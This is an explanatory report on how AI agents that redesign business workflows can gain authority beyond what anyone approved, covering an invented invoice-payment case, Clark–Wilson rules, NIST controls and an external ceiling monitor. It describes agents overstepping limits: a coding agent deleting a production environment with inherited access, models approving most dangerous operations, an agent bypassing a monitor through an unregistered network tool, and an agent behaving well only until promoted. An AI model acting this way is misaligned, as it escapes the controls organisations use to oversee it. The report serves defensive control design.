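# Preventing AI agents from accumulating authority through workflow redesign

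## How redesigning a workflow can give an agent more authority

A workflow is the arrangement of steps, rules, checks and roles an organisation uses to do a piece of work, such as paying a supplier or deciding on a loan. Workflow redesign is a lasting change to that arrangement. Managers and consultants have traditionally done it with staff interviews and flow charts. Organisations are starting to give part of the job to AI agents, which analyse records of past work, find delays and propose a better procedure. In some designs, the agent also implements the new procedure.

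A procedure determines who may do what, so an agent that rewrites the process it works in can end up with more power over the outcome than anyone intended. This can happen through a series of changes that each looked routine. Accountants and computer scientists have long had tools to prevent this kind of build-up, mainly segregation of duties, least privilege and change approval, but they designed them on the assumption that whoever is being controlled does not write the procedures.

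### Agents and process mining

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI agent" for a system that takes in information about its surroundings, decides with some independence how to respond, and acts to reach a goal that a user has set. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes most current agents as a large language model (a program trained on text that can generate prose and code) joined to tools, credentials and an objective. An agent uses its credentials to reach a company's systems through access controls that the company built for people and ordinary software. Unlike older office automation, which follows a fixed script, an agent chooses its next step.

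To redesign a process, an agent needs to know how the work is really done, which it can learn through process mining. Whenever someone opens an invoice, approves a loan or sends a letter, business software logs the case, the activity, the time and often the person. Sorting these entries by case and time shows the path each case took, and combining thousands of paths produces a map of the process, including detours that no manual mentions. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) lists the main uses of process mining. Discovery produces the map, conformance checking compares it with the official procedure, and performance mining measures time and cost. Analysts can also use the log to build a simulation and test a change before making it.

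Agents can already do much of this analysis. In *PMAx*, Antonov, Kourani and colleagues (2026) built two agents that together act as a process analyst. One writes code that runs on the company's own machines, and the other turns the results into a report. The agents used a log of loan applications from a Dutch financial institution to answer five business questions about topics such as typical paths, throughput times and bottlenecks. The researchers checked the code by hand and found it correct.

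*Data-Driven Heuristic-Guided Business Process Redesign* (Sai, Winter and Dijkman, 2026) describes a system that takes an event log and a process diagram and returns a new diagram and a new assignment of people to steps. From a standard catalogue of 29 redesign heuristics, the researchers judged 16 fit for automation and implemented seven. One heuristic identifies steps to delete. A step becomes a candidate if more than half of all cases skip it, if it is short, and if its waiting time is very long relative to its working time. In the researchers' worked example, the cut-offs were a duration of 0.27 hours and a wait of 66 times the working time. A language model then labels the step as redundant, as a conditional quality control or as mandatory. The model has to infer the label from the step's name and its own general knowledge, because the log holds no information about compliance.

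In simulations based on two real logs, mean time per case fell by 8.7% and 61.5%. Most of the larger gain came from ending waits in which work piled up for batch processing, which removes no checks. Another heuristic, which pools the staff who may perform different steps, is more worrying. In 17 synthetic test processes, it proposed eight poolings that the researchers had not built in as correct. The language model accepted six of them, but it had no information about any organisational rule against pooling, and the steps were named only with single letters. Still, pooling can give one party two duties that were deliberately separated, and a log doesn't show whether a separation is deliberate. Sai and colleagues call for expert review before anyone deploys a redesign. Dumas and colleagues envisage future systems in which agents may discover, validate and apply improvements on their own, within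 boundaries that managers set.

### Permission and authority

A permission is a recorded right to perform an operation on a resource, such as editing a supplier record. Authority is everything an agent can cause to happen, whether through its own permissions or through people, programs and other agents that act on its output. Many access reviews treat the two words as near synonyms, as everyday English does.

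*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the distinction between permission and authority with two users, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a file of passwords and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he can still read it. His authority comes partly from the arrangement of permissions (Alice may read the file and may talk to Bob) and partly from Alice's behaviour. From a list of permissions alone, an analyst can sometimes show that Bob will never see the file's contents, but otherwise can conclude only that he might.

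The security researcher Alan Karp gave an everyday example of authority without permission in a mailing-list discussion that Nicol (2026) opened under the title *Permity*. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a home page, yet any visitor can see its contents, because the server reads the file and displays it. Karp added that if the program you call changes its behaviour, your authority changes while your permission stays the same. Redesigning a workflow can therefore change an agent's authority, because it changes the behaviour of the people and programs around the agent.

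Companies already encounter this gap with agents, in both directions. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a company-wide assistant that runs on enterprise credentials. A developer with no access to a code repository can ask the assistant to fetch the code, and so gains the use of the assistant's permission. Parkinson and colleagues use a somewhat narrower term, "effective authority", for the operations an agent can cause the system to perform directly or through credentials and tool servers within its reach. That definition leaves out the clerk who does what the agent's memo recommends, but an analysis of workflows has to include the clerk.

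### An invented example: the accounts-payable agent

The following case and its figures are invented. A manufacturer receives about 4,000 supplier invoices a month. A records clerk maintains the supplier file, which holds each supplier's address, tax number and bank account. A reviewer checks each drafted payment before releasing it. The finance manager approves changes to the procedure. The company installs an agent that can read invoices and draft payments, and gives it the event log so that it can suggest improvements. At this stage the agent cannot send money to the wrong place by itself, because every draft takes the bank account from the supplier file, which only the clerk can edit, and the reviewer must release every payment.

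On 9% of invoices, some detail does not match the supplier's record, and the invoice then waits three days for the clerk to correct the record, which takes two minutes. The agent's first proposal is to make these corrections itself, and the manager agrees. The clerk's step would have met all three cut-offs for deletion in the worked example of Sai and colleagues: 91% of cases skip it, the wait is 2,160 times the working time, and the work is very short. The log did not record that the clerk spent part of those three days waiting for suppliers to confirm new bank accounts by telephone.

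Some months later the agent reports that payments under €2,000 make up 70% of invoices but only 6% of the money, and that reviewers alter one in 500 of them. It proposes that the payment system release these payments without review. The manager accepts, partly because a list of exception rules will still send odd cases to a reviewer, such as duplicate invoice numbers or suppliers whose bank details changed in the past 30 days.

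The exception rules then become the bottleneck. Four out of five flagged invoices turn out to be in order, partly because the agent's own corrections keep triggering the bank-details rule. The agent proposes to decide for itself which invoices count as exceptions. The manager can see that the rules waste time and agrees to the change.

In the last proposal, the agent offers to write the reviewers' instructions and keep them up to date, because reviewers treat similar cases differently. Under the new, shorter instructions, reviewers check a new bank account against the supplier file instead of the signed contract.

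| Stage | New entry in the payment system's permission list | What still stands between a false bank account and a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Read invoices; draft payments | The clerk controls bank details, and a reviewer sees every payment |
| Agent corrects supplier records | Edit supplier records | A reviewer sees every payment |
| Small payments go out without review | None | Under €2,000, the rule on recently changed bank details; above it, a reviewer |
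| Agent decides what is an exception | None | Under €2,000, nothing; above it, a reviewer who checks the contract |
| Agent writes the reviewers' instructions | None | Under €2,000, nothing; above it, a reviewer who checks a file the agent can edit |

The agent can now replace a supplier's bank details, draft a payment of €1,900 against that supplier's next genuine invoice and classify the invoice as ordinary. The payment system will then send the money. Nobody approved letting the agent both change a supplier's bank details and pay that supplier, and its permission list still has no entry for releasing payments. No single change gave the agent this ability. Before the reviewers' instructions changed, reversing any one of the other three changes would have removed it.

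This can happen without a malicious agent. Suppose a fraudster emails an invoice in a real supplier's name with a new account number. The agent treats the account number on file as out of date, replaces it with the new one and pays the invoice. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the fraudster has the authority to redirect a payment despite having no permissions in the company's systems.

### Five routes by which authority grows

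A new permission is the most visible way for an agent to gain authority because it leaves an entry that an auditor can find, but the entry doesn't show how much the permission matters. The right to edit supplier records was fairly harmless while a person checked every payment, and later became dangerous even though its wording hadn't changed. Parkinson and colleagues note that many dangerous authorities are combinations of operations that are each tolerable alone. Old permissions can also allow more than they once did when the agent's surroundings change. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that has permission to diagnose a test failure and later replaces a local test routine with one that uses the network. If the old permission persists, the altered agent may inherit network access that the user never considered when granting it.

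Removing a check can give an agent more authority without changing its permission list, because actions it could already attempt can now take effect without passing that check. Performance data is a poor guide to which checks are safe to remove, since useful and useless checks can produce the same results. If reviewers alter only one payment in 500, they may be wasting their time, or their reviews may be the reason so few bad payments are submitted. An agent that optimises for speed will tend to select such checks for removal because they delay every case but rarely show a benefit.

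Authority also grows when a decision moves to the agent. In the example, the company still follows its procedure of having a reviewer see every exception. But the agent now decides which cases count as exceptions, so the procedure applies only to the cases it labels that way. The same thing happens wherever an agent sorts cases before they are handled, whether by risk, urgency, or the seriousness of a complaint.

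An agent that controls instructions exercises authority through the people who follow them. The reviewers can still refuse any payment above €2,000, and they use that permission in good faith, but the agent has determined what they compare with what. As with Alice and Bob, the reviewer's permission serves the agent's ends. A payment system can't detect this because only a page in a staff handbook has changed.

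The remaining route is delegation to other agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a founding paper of computer security, uses "propagation" to mean that a party with access to something authorises another party. The accounts-payable agent might hand record corrections to a helper agent that it instructs. The helper would then hold the permission to edit bank details, so the first agent's permission list would get shorter, but its authority would not change. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that permissions shrink as they pass down such a chain, and that separate rules govern which permissions a delegating agent may hand on. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) worry that access can widen instead. Company agents usually run with their creator's access, so an agent that a highly cleared employee sets up can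 open restricted data to an agent with lower clearance.

People delegate to agents too, and may hand over more authority than they realise. Wang and colleagues, drawing on press reports, describe an outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. While working on a bug, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and, with it, the engineer's place in the approval process. The two-person sign-off for production changes therefore did not stop Kiro from deleting and recreating an environment, which took a service offline in mainland China for roughly 13 hours. Wang and colleagues found 44 cases of overextended authority among 695 publicly reported incidents, 28 of them involving a high level of autonomy. Most companies do not publish such failures, so these figures show that the pattern occurs but not how often.

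All five routes are hard to police because their effects accumulate. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines semantic privilege escalation for tool use as a sequence of calls in which the user's authorisation covers the effect of each call taken alone, but the effect of the whole sequence goes beyond what the user intended. A system that checks calls one at a time cannot detect this. The definition also fits the invoice example if approved changes replace tool calls, except that a redesign persists, so its effects combine with those of changes made months later. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses the term "selection-induced boundary drift" for the slow version, in which a system admits changes individually and they cumulatively widen an agent's scope or authority.

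### The three controls

Segregation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can complete it alone. The standard example is requiring two signatures on a cheque. Accountants developed the practice to prevent a trusted employee from being able to both commit a fraud (or make a mistake) and hide it. Bookkeeping usually separates four functions: authorising a transaction, holding the asset, recording the transaction, and reconciling the records afterwards. The company in the example began with a sound division, in which the clerk kept the supplier file and the reviewer released payments. The redesign gave both functions to one agent, although no document describes this as a merger of roles.

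Least privilege means giving each party only the permissions its present work requires. Saltzer and Schroeder described it as a design principle for both programs and users. They wanted to limit the damage from an accident or error in a program that could touch far more than its job called for, and they added that fewer privileges also mean fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Practice falls well short of the principle. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more privilege than they needed. Much of this is privilege creep, the gradual build-up of permissions that someone granted for a reason and nobody withdrew. Companies look for it by searching for unused permissions, but that search would not flag the accounts-payable agent,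 which uses all of its permissions every day. Miller and Shapiro point out that the principle can mean either least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. The agent meets the standard of least permission reasonably well but falls far short of least authority.

Change approval means requiring someone other than the author to accept a change before it takes effect. It guards against a programmer putting faulty or fraudulent code into use without anyone else seeing it, so many IT departments assign the request, development, review and installation of a change to different people. Outside approval is also meant to stop users from gaining access indirectly, since a user who can't open a file may still be able to change the rule that protects it, or change who may change that rule. In the invoice example, the finance manager wrote none of the proposals and approved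 every one on accurate figures. The control worked as intended each time, but each review covered only a single change.

### Four views on prevention

People disagree about which part of this problem to fix. Some think companies should apply to agents the internal controls they already apply to staff, and can point to the Clark–Wilson rules, a 1987 scheme for protecting business records, as a version that software can enforce. Zhang and Zhang argue for a fixed ceiling on what an agent can ever do under a grant of authority. A monitor outside the agent's control would enforce the ceiling, and neither changes in the agent nor a record of good performance could raise it. Others would let authority rise and fall with the needs of the work and the agent's performance. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research programme close to this view,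 in which agents can modify processes and organisational rules frame what they may do. Still others think control of procedures matters more than permissions, because an agent that writes the rules, categories and instructions can steer the outcome with hardly any permissions of its own.

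## The case for applying existing internal controls to agents

People who take this view treat an agent as an insider. In security work, an insider is anyone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems who could do harm with it, whether through malice, by mistake or because an outsider tricked them. Companies can't tell in advance which employees will be dishonest or careless, so they limit what each person can do alone, keep records and have someone else check their work. These controls don't require knowing what an insider is thinking, which makes them useful when the insider is a language model.

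Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful employee who may make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, according to The Next Web. He also wants an authorised person to be able to stop the model partway through a task. The telecoms company Ericsson had already called agents "new insiders" in a filing to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had asked for advice on securing them. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviews more than 80 such filings from March 2026. The most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. The official summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues,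 2026), reports wide agreement that established security principles remain relevant but need adapting. Many of the filers sell products that fit the existing frameworks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

### The Clark–Wilson rules

The most precise version of this approach for business records dates from 1987, when David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, a security consultant at the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, published *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They observed that military computer security was mainly about keeping secrets, while businesses worried more about fraud and error. They turned two old bookkeeping habits into rules that software could help enforce.

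One habit is the well-formed transaction. A bookkeeper makes matching entries in two accounts instead of overwriting a balance, so a one-sided change shows up when the books fail to balance. Similarly, in Clark and Wilson's scheme, every change to protected data goes through a program called a transformation procedure. Before anyone uses the procedure, someone must certify it, which means examining it and vouching that it always leaves valid data valid. People do most of this certification, and the computer ensures that only certified procedures touch the data.

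The other habit is separation of duty. The system keeps a list of triples, each naming a user, a procedure and the data the procedure may touch. For example, a triple might name a clerk, the procedure "correct a supplier record" and the supplier file. The clerk can then correct records with that procedure but do nothing else to the file. The system refuses any request that matches no triple. Someone must also certify that the list as a whole keeps incompatible duties apart. In Clark and Wilson's purchasing example, a person who could authorise an order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment could buy from a fictitious company and pay it.

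Two more rules matter for agents. The first is that data from outside the system is untrusted until a procedure has checked it, and that procedure must turn every possible input into valid data or reject it. The second is that anyone who can certify a procedure may not execute it. Elsewhere in the paper, Clark and Wilson word the second rule more broadly, barring anyone who can create or certify a procedure from executing it, at least on live data. They wanted every change to the set of procedures to require at least two people.

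### The invoice agent under these rules

If the manufacturer in the invoice example had run its accounts this way, it would have started with three triples, and each of the agent's first two proposals would have added one more.

| User | Procedure | Data | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Correct a supplier record | Supplier file | At the start |
| Agent | Draft a payment | Supplier file, payment queue | At the start |
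| Reviewer | Release a payment | Payment queue | At the start |
| Agent | Correct a supplier record | Supplier file | First proposal |
| Agent | Release a payment | Payments under €2,000 | Second proposal |

The rule on outside data applies to the first proposal, because the agent would copy a bank account number from a supplier's invoice into the protected supplier file. The certifier has to ask whether the procedure would reject a false account number. The clerk's version usually would have, because the clerk telephoned the supplier. The agent's version accepts whatever account the invoice gives, so the certifier should refuse it until it includes an equivalent check. This depends on the certifier finding out about the telephone calls, which the event log never recorded. But someone who must vouch for every possible input at least has a reason to ask the clerk what happened during those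 three days.

The second proposal shows what triples add to an ordinary permission list. When the payment system began releasing small payments without review, its permission list gained no entry. Under Clark and Wilson's rules, every procedure runs on behalf of a named user, so the company would have to record who releases these payments. The accurate entry would be the agent, because its draft triggers the release. Whoever certifies the list would then see that the agent can change bank details, draft payments and release them. The company could hide the conflict again by naming a service account as the user, and the rules don't prevent a careless certifier from accepting that.

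In the third proposal, the agent decides which invoices count as exceptions, and the release procedure uses its label as an input. A forged invoice can mislead the agent, so the company should treat the label as untrusted too. The release procedure would then have to be safe whatever the label is, but it isn't, because the label "ordinary" is enough to let a small payment through.

The fourth proposal would probably pass. The reviewers' instructions are a document for people to read, and the triples govern programs.

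The company never broke the narrow form of the rule that a certifier may not execute, because the agent wrote the proposals and the finance manager certified them. The broader form would stop the agent from running any payment procedure it had written. The company could still have an agent redesign the process, but another party would have to handle the invoices, and people may disagree about whether a second agent counts as another party. Even the narrow rule would exclude some of the future systems that Dumas and colleagues envisage, those in which one agent validates an improvement and then works under it.

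The old rules would have flagged three of the four steps, including one that did not show up in the payment system's permissions. The finance manager had asked whether each change would save time at an acceptable risk. A Clark–Wilson certifier has to ask what the agent could do with everything on the list, which is a better question but takes longer to answer.

### What six cyber agencies recommend

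Government guidance on agents takes a similar line. On 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the release of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint advice from CISA and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, on the grounds that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. They also warn that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider threat, exploiting its legitimate access while it appears to work normally.

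Their term for privilege creep is "scope creep". Most of their examples concern access that was too broad from the start, such as a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings, not just the requester's. Gradual creep appears in a scenario about procurement. To reduce friction, an organisation gives an agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and, through the agent, modifies contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. The agent's authority grows because others rely on it more, even though its permissions stay the same.

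The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend an outright ban on agents changing their own privileges. They would also prohibit unapproved delegation that lacks an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. They say the people who design or operate a system should decide when an action needs human approval, and should not delegate that decision to the agent. In the invoice example, the third proposal delegated that decision to the agent for small payments.

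For access reviews, the agencies advise organisations to log every change of identity or privilege, audit regularly for drift, and periodically compare the register of approved agents with those actually running. They set no interval for these reviews. They also recommend checking authorisation at each request, because an organisation that checks only at start-up may keep relying on an outdated decision, and they recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity. A two-person rule can't work if the system counts an agent and an engineer as the same person, and Amazon's coding agent Kiro lacked that kind of separation before the outage of December 2025.

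Two reservations weaken the agencies' support for the insider view. The agencies concede that governance designed for people does not always carry over well to autonomous agents. They also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice would apply the familiar controls but would not let agents pay suppliers or do much of the other work that those controls exist to protect.

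### The NIST controls

Auditors who want something more specific can use NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of numbered controls from which an organisation selects those it needs. Four of them address most of the problem of agents accumulating authority through workflow redesign.

AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify the duties that need separating and define access rights that keep them apart. NIST notes that violations can span several systems, so organisations should consider all their systems together. That is sound advice for the manufacturer, whose supplier file, payment system and staff handbook might each have a different owner. The control refers to the duties of "individuals", so it is debatable whether it covers agents.

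AC-6, the control on least privilege, applies to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", so as written it covers agents. One of its enhancements (optional additions to a control) calls for reviewing, at intervals the organisation chooses, whether the reason for each privilege still holds, and removing privileges that are no longer justified. Another warns that a program running with more privilege than its user can indirectly give that user more than anyone assigned. This happens when a developer asks a company-wide assistant to fetch code from a repository the developer can't access.

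The two change controls cover more than Clark and Wilson did. CM-3, on configuration change control, requires an organisation to review proposed changes with their security effects in mind, approve or reject them, and keep a record. CM-5 restricts who may make changes. Its text, reproduced in STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change*, mentions changes to "the operational procedures related to the system" as well as to hardware and software, and advises organisations to let only qualified and authorised individuals initiate them. An enhancement, reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, requires two qualified individuals to approve and implement a change, and it can also apply to operational procedures. An auditor could therefore treat the agent's rewrite of the reviewers' instructions as a controlled change, even though no program changed. The company would first have to list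 the handbook as a controlled item, and I.T. departments may not think of a staff handbook as theirs to control.

NIST has not yet specified how these controls apply to agents, but it plans to do so through overlays, which adapt the catalogue to a particular technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* justifies this approach on the grounds that the controls offer a common foundation for managing risk to AI systems, using methods similar to those for other software. In a January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) put the overlay for single-agent and multi-agent systems last in a series of five publications and expected to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants. It lists AC-6 as included and CM-3 and CM-5 as proposed. AC-5 is on neither list, but NIST describes the lists as incomplete and assumes that organisations already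 have a standard set of controls in place.

The most visible change since then has been to the project's name. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026), the project was renamed on 20 October, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The single-agent and multi-agent overlays are still only proposed use cases, so a company that wants to hold an agent to SP 800-53 today must adapt the controls itself.

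Researchers have also endorsed part of the insider approach. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents sets out ten principles, the first of which is least privilege. Bengio and colleagues also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt them. This supports the claim that organisations mostly need to use the tools they have, but it does not settle whether those tools are enough for an agent that writes procedures rather than only following them.

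### How poorly organisations keep these controls

The main objection is that organisations don't apply these controls properly even to people and ordinary software. If access reviews rarely remove permissions from an employee's account, it isn't obvious why they would work better for an agent that works faster and requests more access.

The two figures that Parkinson and colleagues cite for over-privilege measure different things. The 1% figure for cloud identities comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks* report. Microsoft sold software for managing such permissions. Also, some unused permissions are necessary, such as those of an emergency account that may go unused for years. The 99.8% figure for GitHub workflows comes from Koishybayev and colleagues' *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (2022). Those workflows had write access to a repository when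 read access would have been enough. GitHub granted write access by default at the time, and almost nobody changed the setting. In 2023 GitHub made read-only access the default for new repositories. The second figure is therefore mostly evidence that people accept the permissions they start with, so a company that wants least privilege for its agents should not rely on anyone trimming their permissions later.

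More recent evidence on agents supports the same conclusion. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Although 84% said they could see how AI systems reach data and other systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Sixty-two per cent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

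Dropping a sign-off isn't always a mistake, and the survey can't show how many of those approvals were worth keeping. Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet when respondents named their two main controls, about a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, fewer than chose any other control. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that it is hard to say what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Companies therefore put off restricting the agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

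Existing controls also rely partly on people's fear of being caught, and better housekeeping would not make that work on agents. Separated duties protect a company unless the people involved conspire, and people who conspire risk their jobs and perhaps prison. Some earlier schemes for limiting access relied openly on employees' wish to avoid an audit. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent has no fear of audit, so software must enforce the limit directly. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that federal definitions of a security incident are also a poor fit when an authorised agent causes the harm. The accounts-payable agent would be such a case, since the company had authorised everything it did.

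### Issuing permissions for each task

Defenders of existing controls can reply that an agent is easier to control than a person in one important way, because a company can reissue the agent's permissions for every task. An employee's access usually goes with the job. Employees couldn't work if an administrator had to adjust their accounts every few minutes, so companies grant enough access for everything the job might involve, and unneeded permissions build up. But another program can give an agent a new credential as each task starts, one that lasts only until the task ends.

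In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a user connects a coding assistant to GitHub with an older type of access token. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository that the user can reach. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools in that repository. The next job might be to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve a different repository. Any fixed set of permissions that covers all three jobs is too broad for each of them. Separate credentials for each job would fit its needs and leave no leftover access for a later review to find.

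The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this approach as a remedy for scope creep. They want organisations to replace long-lived credentials with ones that expire when the job is complete, set privileges for each sub-task, and revoke elevated rights as soon as the sub-task ends. Some companies already give human administrators temporary access for sensitive work. Doing so for every action of every employee would be prohibitively expensive, but it may not be for agents. The figures on over-privilege describe permissions that remain until somebody remembers to remove them. Credentials with an expiry time address this problem fairly well, because they lapse even if everybody forgets about them.

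It remains hard to work out what permissions a task needs, and Parkinson and colleagues cite evidence that estimates can be too narrow or too broad. Redesign makes this harder because the workflow determines what counts as a task and what the task requires. Once the finance manager has accepted the first proposal, correcting a supplier's bank details is a legitimate task for the accounts-payable agent. The issuing program would grant permission to edit one record and withdraw it two minutes later. The following week it would do the same with permission to draft one payment to that supplier. The agent would never hold more permission than its current task required, but it could still send the money to an account it had entered itself. To prevent this, someone has to check which tasks the same agent may perform at different times, as Clark and Wilson's certifier does with the list of triples.

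## The case for a fixed limit enforced outside the agent

The Clark–Wilson rules and the NIST controls both rely on a person to examine a proposed change and decide whether to accept it. In the invoice example, that person was the finance manager, and the agent supplied the figures behind every decision. Supporters of a fixed limit want the company to decide in advance the most an agent may ever do, so that the boundary doesn't depend on someone resisting a good argument every time. In their view, a rule that the agent can edit or argue with isn't a boundary. An external monitor, a program outside the agent's control, would enforce the limit by checking every protected action before it runs.

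Written instructions to a model are a much weaker safeguard than a fixed limit enforced outside it. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) to seek explicit approval before any dangerous operation, then had each judge 150 cases five times. By Jing's count, they permitted 349 of 447 dangerous operations, or 78.1%. One model treated a bare request to run a command as the approval it was supposed to seek. Jing counted a model's request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would approve its own request, so the figure would presumably be lower with an attentive person answering. The models were also inconsistent, with repeated runs of the same case agreeing only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

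*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) calls a policy "agent-inaccessible" if the agent cannot directly read, modify, select, forge or bypass it on the paths it covers. Storing the policy in a separate file is not enough to meet this definition. Selection is the easiest of these routes to overlook. An agent that can state its own identity could get a more lenient policy by claiming to be a different agent, so in this design the platform attaches the identity to each call. The owner's policy sets the maximum permissions, and an individual agent's policy can only reduce them. The definition does not rule out an agent persuading the owner to change the policy.

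### The ceiling model

Zhang and Zhang give this view its most exact form. They start from the problem that a user authorises an agent in one state and the agent then changes, by storing new memories, adding tools, revising its workflow or moving to another phase of the task. Their model has a grant fix three things at the outset:

- a ceiling B, which is the set of protected effects that the agent may ever produce under the grant;
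- an initial active authority, which lies within B;
- a "transition envelope", which lists the kinds of change the grant may survive.

An effect has a type and a resource, such as updating a file in a particular repository. At any moment the system may propose a new set of effects, P′, for the agent to hold. The monitor then sets the active authority P to whatever P′ and B have in common:

P = P′ ∩ B

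The agent can always give up authority. To gain more, or to exchange one power for another, it must meet conditions set in the grant. The monitor applies the formula in every case, and only a new grant from the user can replace B. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents that rewrite themselves, makes a comparable check at each operation, intersecting the agent's configured authority with any ceiling set for the task.

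Zhang and Zhang accept that an agent's needs vary, and can change even when the agent doesn't. A coding agent that moves from testing its work to publishing it needs a new power, although its model and tools are the same. But the system works out the need from the agent's own state and plan. If an attacker has corrupted that state, the computed need is corrupted too, and a system that simply granted whatever the task seemed to require would grant authority based on the attacker's input.

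The transition envelope deals with a separate problem. Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that can make an old grant stale:

- the agent's model, instructions or memory;
- its tools and credentials;
- its helper agents;
- the phase of the task;
- the outside content that influences it;
- the enforcement around it, such as the approval policy or the log.

If a kind of change outside the envelope occurs, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if everything the agent can do is still below the ceiling. For example, switching to another company's model may not change the agent's possible effects, but the user never approved that model.

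### The non-amplification theorem

The model's main result is that changes in the agent cannot take its protected effects beyond the ceilings that the user issued. Write Req(a) for the effects that the monitor takes an action a to be requesting, and Eff(S, a) for the effects the action really has when the agent and its surroundings are in state S. The proof is one chain, in which ⊆ means "is contained in":

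Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

Every protected effect has to pass through the monitor, so any that occurs came from an action the monitor admitted. The action's real effects lie within what the monitor took it to request. The monitor admits an action only if the request lies within the active authority, and the formula above keeps the active authority within the ceiling. If a helper agent took the action, its authority lies within its parent's, and so on up a finite chain to a ceiling that the user issued.

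The proof is this short because the assumptions do most of the work. Zhang and Zhang's fuller version spells them out.

| Assumption | What it demands in practice |
|---|---|
| Every protected effect passes through the monitor | No side door, such as a bulk import, an administrator's tool or another agent's login |
| An action never does more than the monitor takes it to request | The monitor judges an action by what it can cause, not by the name of the tool |
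| The monitor's picture never understates what the agent can do | Tools, settings and surrounding rules don't change without the monitor registering it |
| Helper agents receive no more than their parent holds | The monitor checks each delegation and refuses anything wider |
| The agent cannot alter the monitor, its grants or its log | Nobody gives the agent the job of maintaining them |
| Each action draws on a single grant | The agent can't add two grants together to justify one action |

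The monitor must account for everything the agent could achieve by chaining permitted actions, and this is the hardest requirement to meet. Nobody can compute the full set of outcomes exactly in general, because the permitted actions may include running arbitrary programs. The monitor therefore has to overestimate what the agent could do, which means refusing some harmless work.

Zhang and Zhang also prove that the requirement can't be dropped. In their construction, a coding agent may run local tests but may not use the network. The agent's software reloads its settings with a new network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs its tests in a way that sends the output to an outside server. The monitor admits the request because the grant allows local tests. It applies its rule correctly but uses outdated information, and the agent can repeat the action without limit.

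### Evidence that the agent produces

Companies often want to give an agent more freedom once it has a good record. Zhang and Zhang allow this below the ceiling, but they don't let a good record move the ceiling, because the evidence often comes from the same session that would gain authority. A low error rate or a history of passed tests may show that an agent is competent, but not that it will resist a forged invoice. An agent controlled by an attacker can also behave well until it qualifies for more freedom.

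If an agent can produce, by its own conduct, the evidence for every level of authority up to B, then the lowest limit anyone can prove on its authority is B, whatever level it holds today. A company that starts an agent on read-only access and promises it payment rights after it processes 1,000 invoices without error has, for security purposes, already granted payment rights. A lower limit is provable only if promotion depends on something the agent cannot bring about, such as a fresh signature from a person, an outside audit, a test the agent cannot run on itself, or a set date.

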